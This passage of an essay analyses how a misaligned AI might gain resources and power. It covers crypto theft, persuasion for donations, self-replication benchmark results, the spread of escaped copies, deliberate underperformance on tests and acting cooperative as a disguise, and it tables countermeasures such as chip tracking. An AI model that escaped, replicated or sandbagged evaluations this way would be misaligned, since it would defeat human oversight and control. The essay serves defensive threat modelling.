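Human thieves have taken sums that would give an AI a good start. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. That is more than the $1 billion the imaginary AI in the earlier example started with. North Korea's hackers had years of practice and a state that protected them from arrest.

### Persuading people to give

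An AI could use persuasion to get money and help without breaking any law. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

The donations make this stronger evidence than a survey of opinions, because people gave something up. An AI could also have far more conversations than a person. If a canvasser raised an average of $1 per conversation and had 30 conversations a day, they would raise $30 a day. An AI that averaged $3 and had a million conversations a day, through many copies, would raise $3 million. The real figure would be lower, because the easiest donors give first and people who hear the same appeal every week stop answering.

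A donation is also a small favour compared with lending savings to a stranger or hiding a computer from the police. Banks make large loans through committees that ask for accounts and security, partly so that one persuasive applicant can't talk them into a bad loan. Persuasion might help an AI most with people without such procedures, such as its nominees or the engineers who control its computers. The study does not test this kind of influence, which would build up over months and involve people who know they have a lot to lose.

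### Copying itself onto other computers

An AI that can copy itself may be able to get computing power without buying it. The best public test of this ability is *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025. It divides self-replication into getting money and computers, copying the model out of its developer's systems, starting it up elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions.

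The models could rent computers from cloud firms and copy model files out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. So they were weakest at the two things they would most need to do to accumulate resources over a long period, which are to get suppliers to accept them and to keep operating.

These results are old. The best model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimates that it completed about half of hour-long tasks. By May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of 16 hours or more, the longest its tests can measure. A 2026 model would probably do much better on *RepliBench*, so the scores are closer to a minimum than to a current estimate. Being able to complete longer tasks should help particularly with keeping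 copies running, but it will not get a model past an identity check that requires a real face and passport.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024) found no decisive barrier to escaped AI agents spreading on a large scale. Even a small share of existing email fraud could bring them hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the authorities might struggle to find copies scattered across many hidden sites. The paper analyzes what seems possible without testing it, and it assumes that capable agents have already escaped and can sustain themselves.

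Whether escaped copies spread or die out depends on a simple product:

*Copies each copy leaves behind = new computers it takes over per day × days before someone removes it*

The number of copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before it is removed. A copy that takes over a new computer every five days and survives for ten makes two. If defenders learn to remove copies within four days, each makes 0.8 on average, and the population shrinks. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy to win, as long as they remove copies quickly enough on average.

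Large models make their task easier. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers can go unnoticed for months because they take a little computing power from each of many ordinary machines. A frontier model needs groups of expensive specialized chips that work closely together, and their owners usually rent them out by the hour and notice when some go missing. This protection will weaken if developers find ways to run very capable models on cheaper machines.

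### Why a thief still needs other people

Theft may shorten the time during which an AI needs other people's trust, but it probably doesn't remove the need. The AI still has to spend the stolen money on chips, electricity and labour, and the people who sell these things can refuse or ask questions.

In February 2016 thieves sent orders to move nearly $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Banks stopped most of the payments, but the thieves got away with about $81 million and passed much of it through casinos in the Philippines. The thieves who robbed Bybit did better because cryptocurrency let them avoid banks, and the exchange froze only a few per cent of the money in the following weeks. So an AI might be able to keep a stolen fortune, but it would have more trouble using the money to build a chip factory, which involves years of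 contracts with suppliers who want to know who the buyer is.

Even a successful theft would leave an AI many years away from owning a large share of the world's wealth. An AI that began with $1 million and doubled its money every year would need more than 27 years to own a tenth of the world's wealth, if that wealth grew by 5 per cent a year. Stealing $1.5 billion at the start would cut this to about 16 years. During that time the AI would have to deal with sellers, banks, courts and tax offices like any other rich company, and the police would still be looking for the money.

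This objection is strongest against an AI whose lead is modest. An AI with a larger lead would not have to buy what it needed if it could design and build it with machines it already controlled, or frighten governments into supplying it. Britain paid Chinese labourers as its army moved along the coast, but it didn't need the Qing government's permission to hire them. It is unclear how an AI would reach that position without first buying many ordinary things from people, unless a developer gave it factories and robots in good faith.

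### Three sizes of lead

The table shows how the two models might apply to a misaligned AI, depending on how far ahead it is. The speeds are rough judgements based on the examples in this and earlier sections.

| Size of the AI's lead | Model that fits | Likely speed | Early signs | Measures that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rough parity:** rivals with similar AIs can match it at most tasks | Capital mobilization | Decades at ordinary returns, 10 to 20 years at very high ones | Growing loans, property and contracts in the names of companies or nominees; firms and officials who depend on its business | Identity checks; public records of who owns companies; limits on what an AI may own; courts and lenders that can still say no |
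| **Modest lead:** it is much better at a few useful things, until others catch up | Both: capability brings the first money, then trade and credit multiply it | Months to several years | Unexplained thefts; missing computing time; profits that competitors can't explain; people who follow its advice against their own interest | Quick repair of security flaws; shared reports of incidents; freezes on stolen funds; tracking of advanced chips; equally good AIs for defenders |
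| **Large lead:** opponents can't close the gap by spending more | Capability superiority | Days to months, after quiet preparation | Very few outside the developer; inside it, tampering with records or tests that give inconsistent results | Action before the lead exists: protection of model files, testing before release, limits on training, and data centres that people can reliably shut down |

Several of the measures come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who want governments to know where advanced chips are and to protect the files that contain the best models. They propose this mainly to keep AI away from terrorists and hostile states, but the same controls would make it harder for an AI to copy itself. Chip tracking would do little against an AI that could already use a willing developer's data centres.

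One way to tell the cases apart is to see whether extra spending on defence works. If a bank doubles its security budget and AI agents succeed half as often, the two sides are close enough in capability for money to matter, but not if the success rate hardly changes. Testers could measure this by running the same attack against a weak defence and a strong one, which would be more informative than a single success rate against a simulated target.

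How long the lead lasts also matters. Indian rulers took about 20 years to catch up with the Company's infantry, and then the side with better credit won. China had still not caught up with Britain 14 years after the peace of 1842, and lost again in the war that began in 1856. If rival developers usually match a new AI ability within a few months, an AI has to use its lead in that time or go back to competing for money. A lead that lasted a year or more, despite rivals spending heavily to catch up, would be a reason to take the bottom row seriously.

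An AI's behaviour also offers some evidence of its capability. One that pays high interest, hires nominees and keeps its promises to suppliers presumably needs other people's money and help. But an AI with a large lead might do all of this as a disguise, and a misaligned one might deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities, so a lack of alarming results can't rule out a large lead. The best evidence might come from settings where the AI has a reason to do its best, such as earning money it is allowed to keep.

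The clash in November 1839 gave the Qing government good evidence of its position against the British seven months before the British fleet arrived, but that evidence never reached the capital. Lin reported the clash without any hint of defeat, and the emperor believed that his navy had won a great victory. Small incidents involving AI agents could give governments similar early evidence of their own position, and the companies that report them have similar reasons to make them sound better than they were. This is reason enough to want reports from investigators whom the developer doesn't employ.
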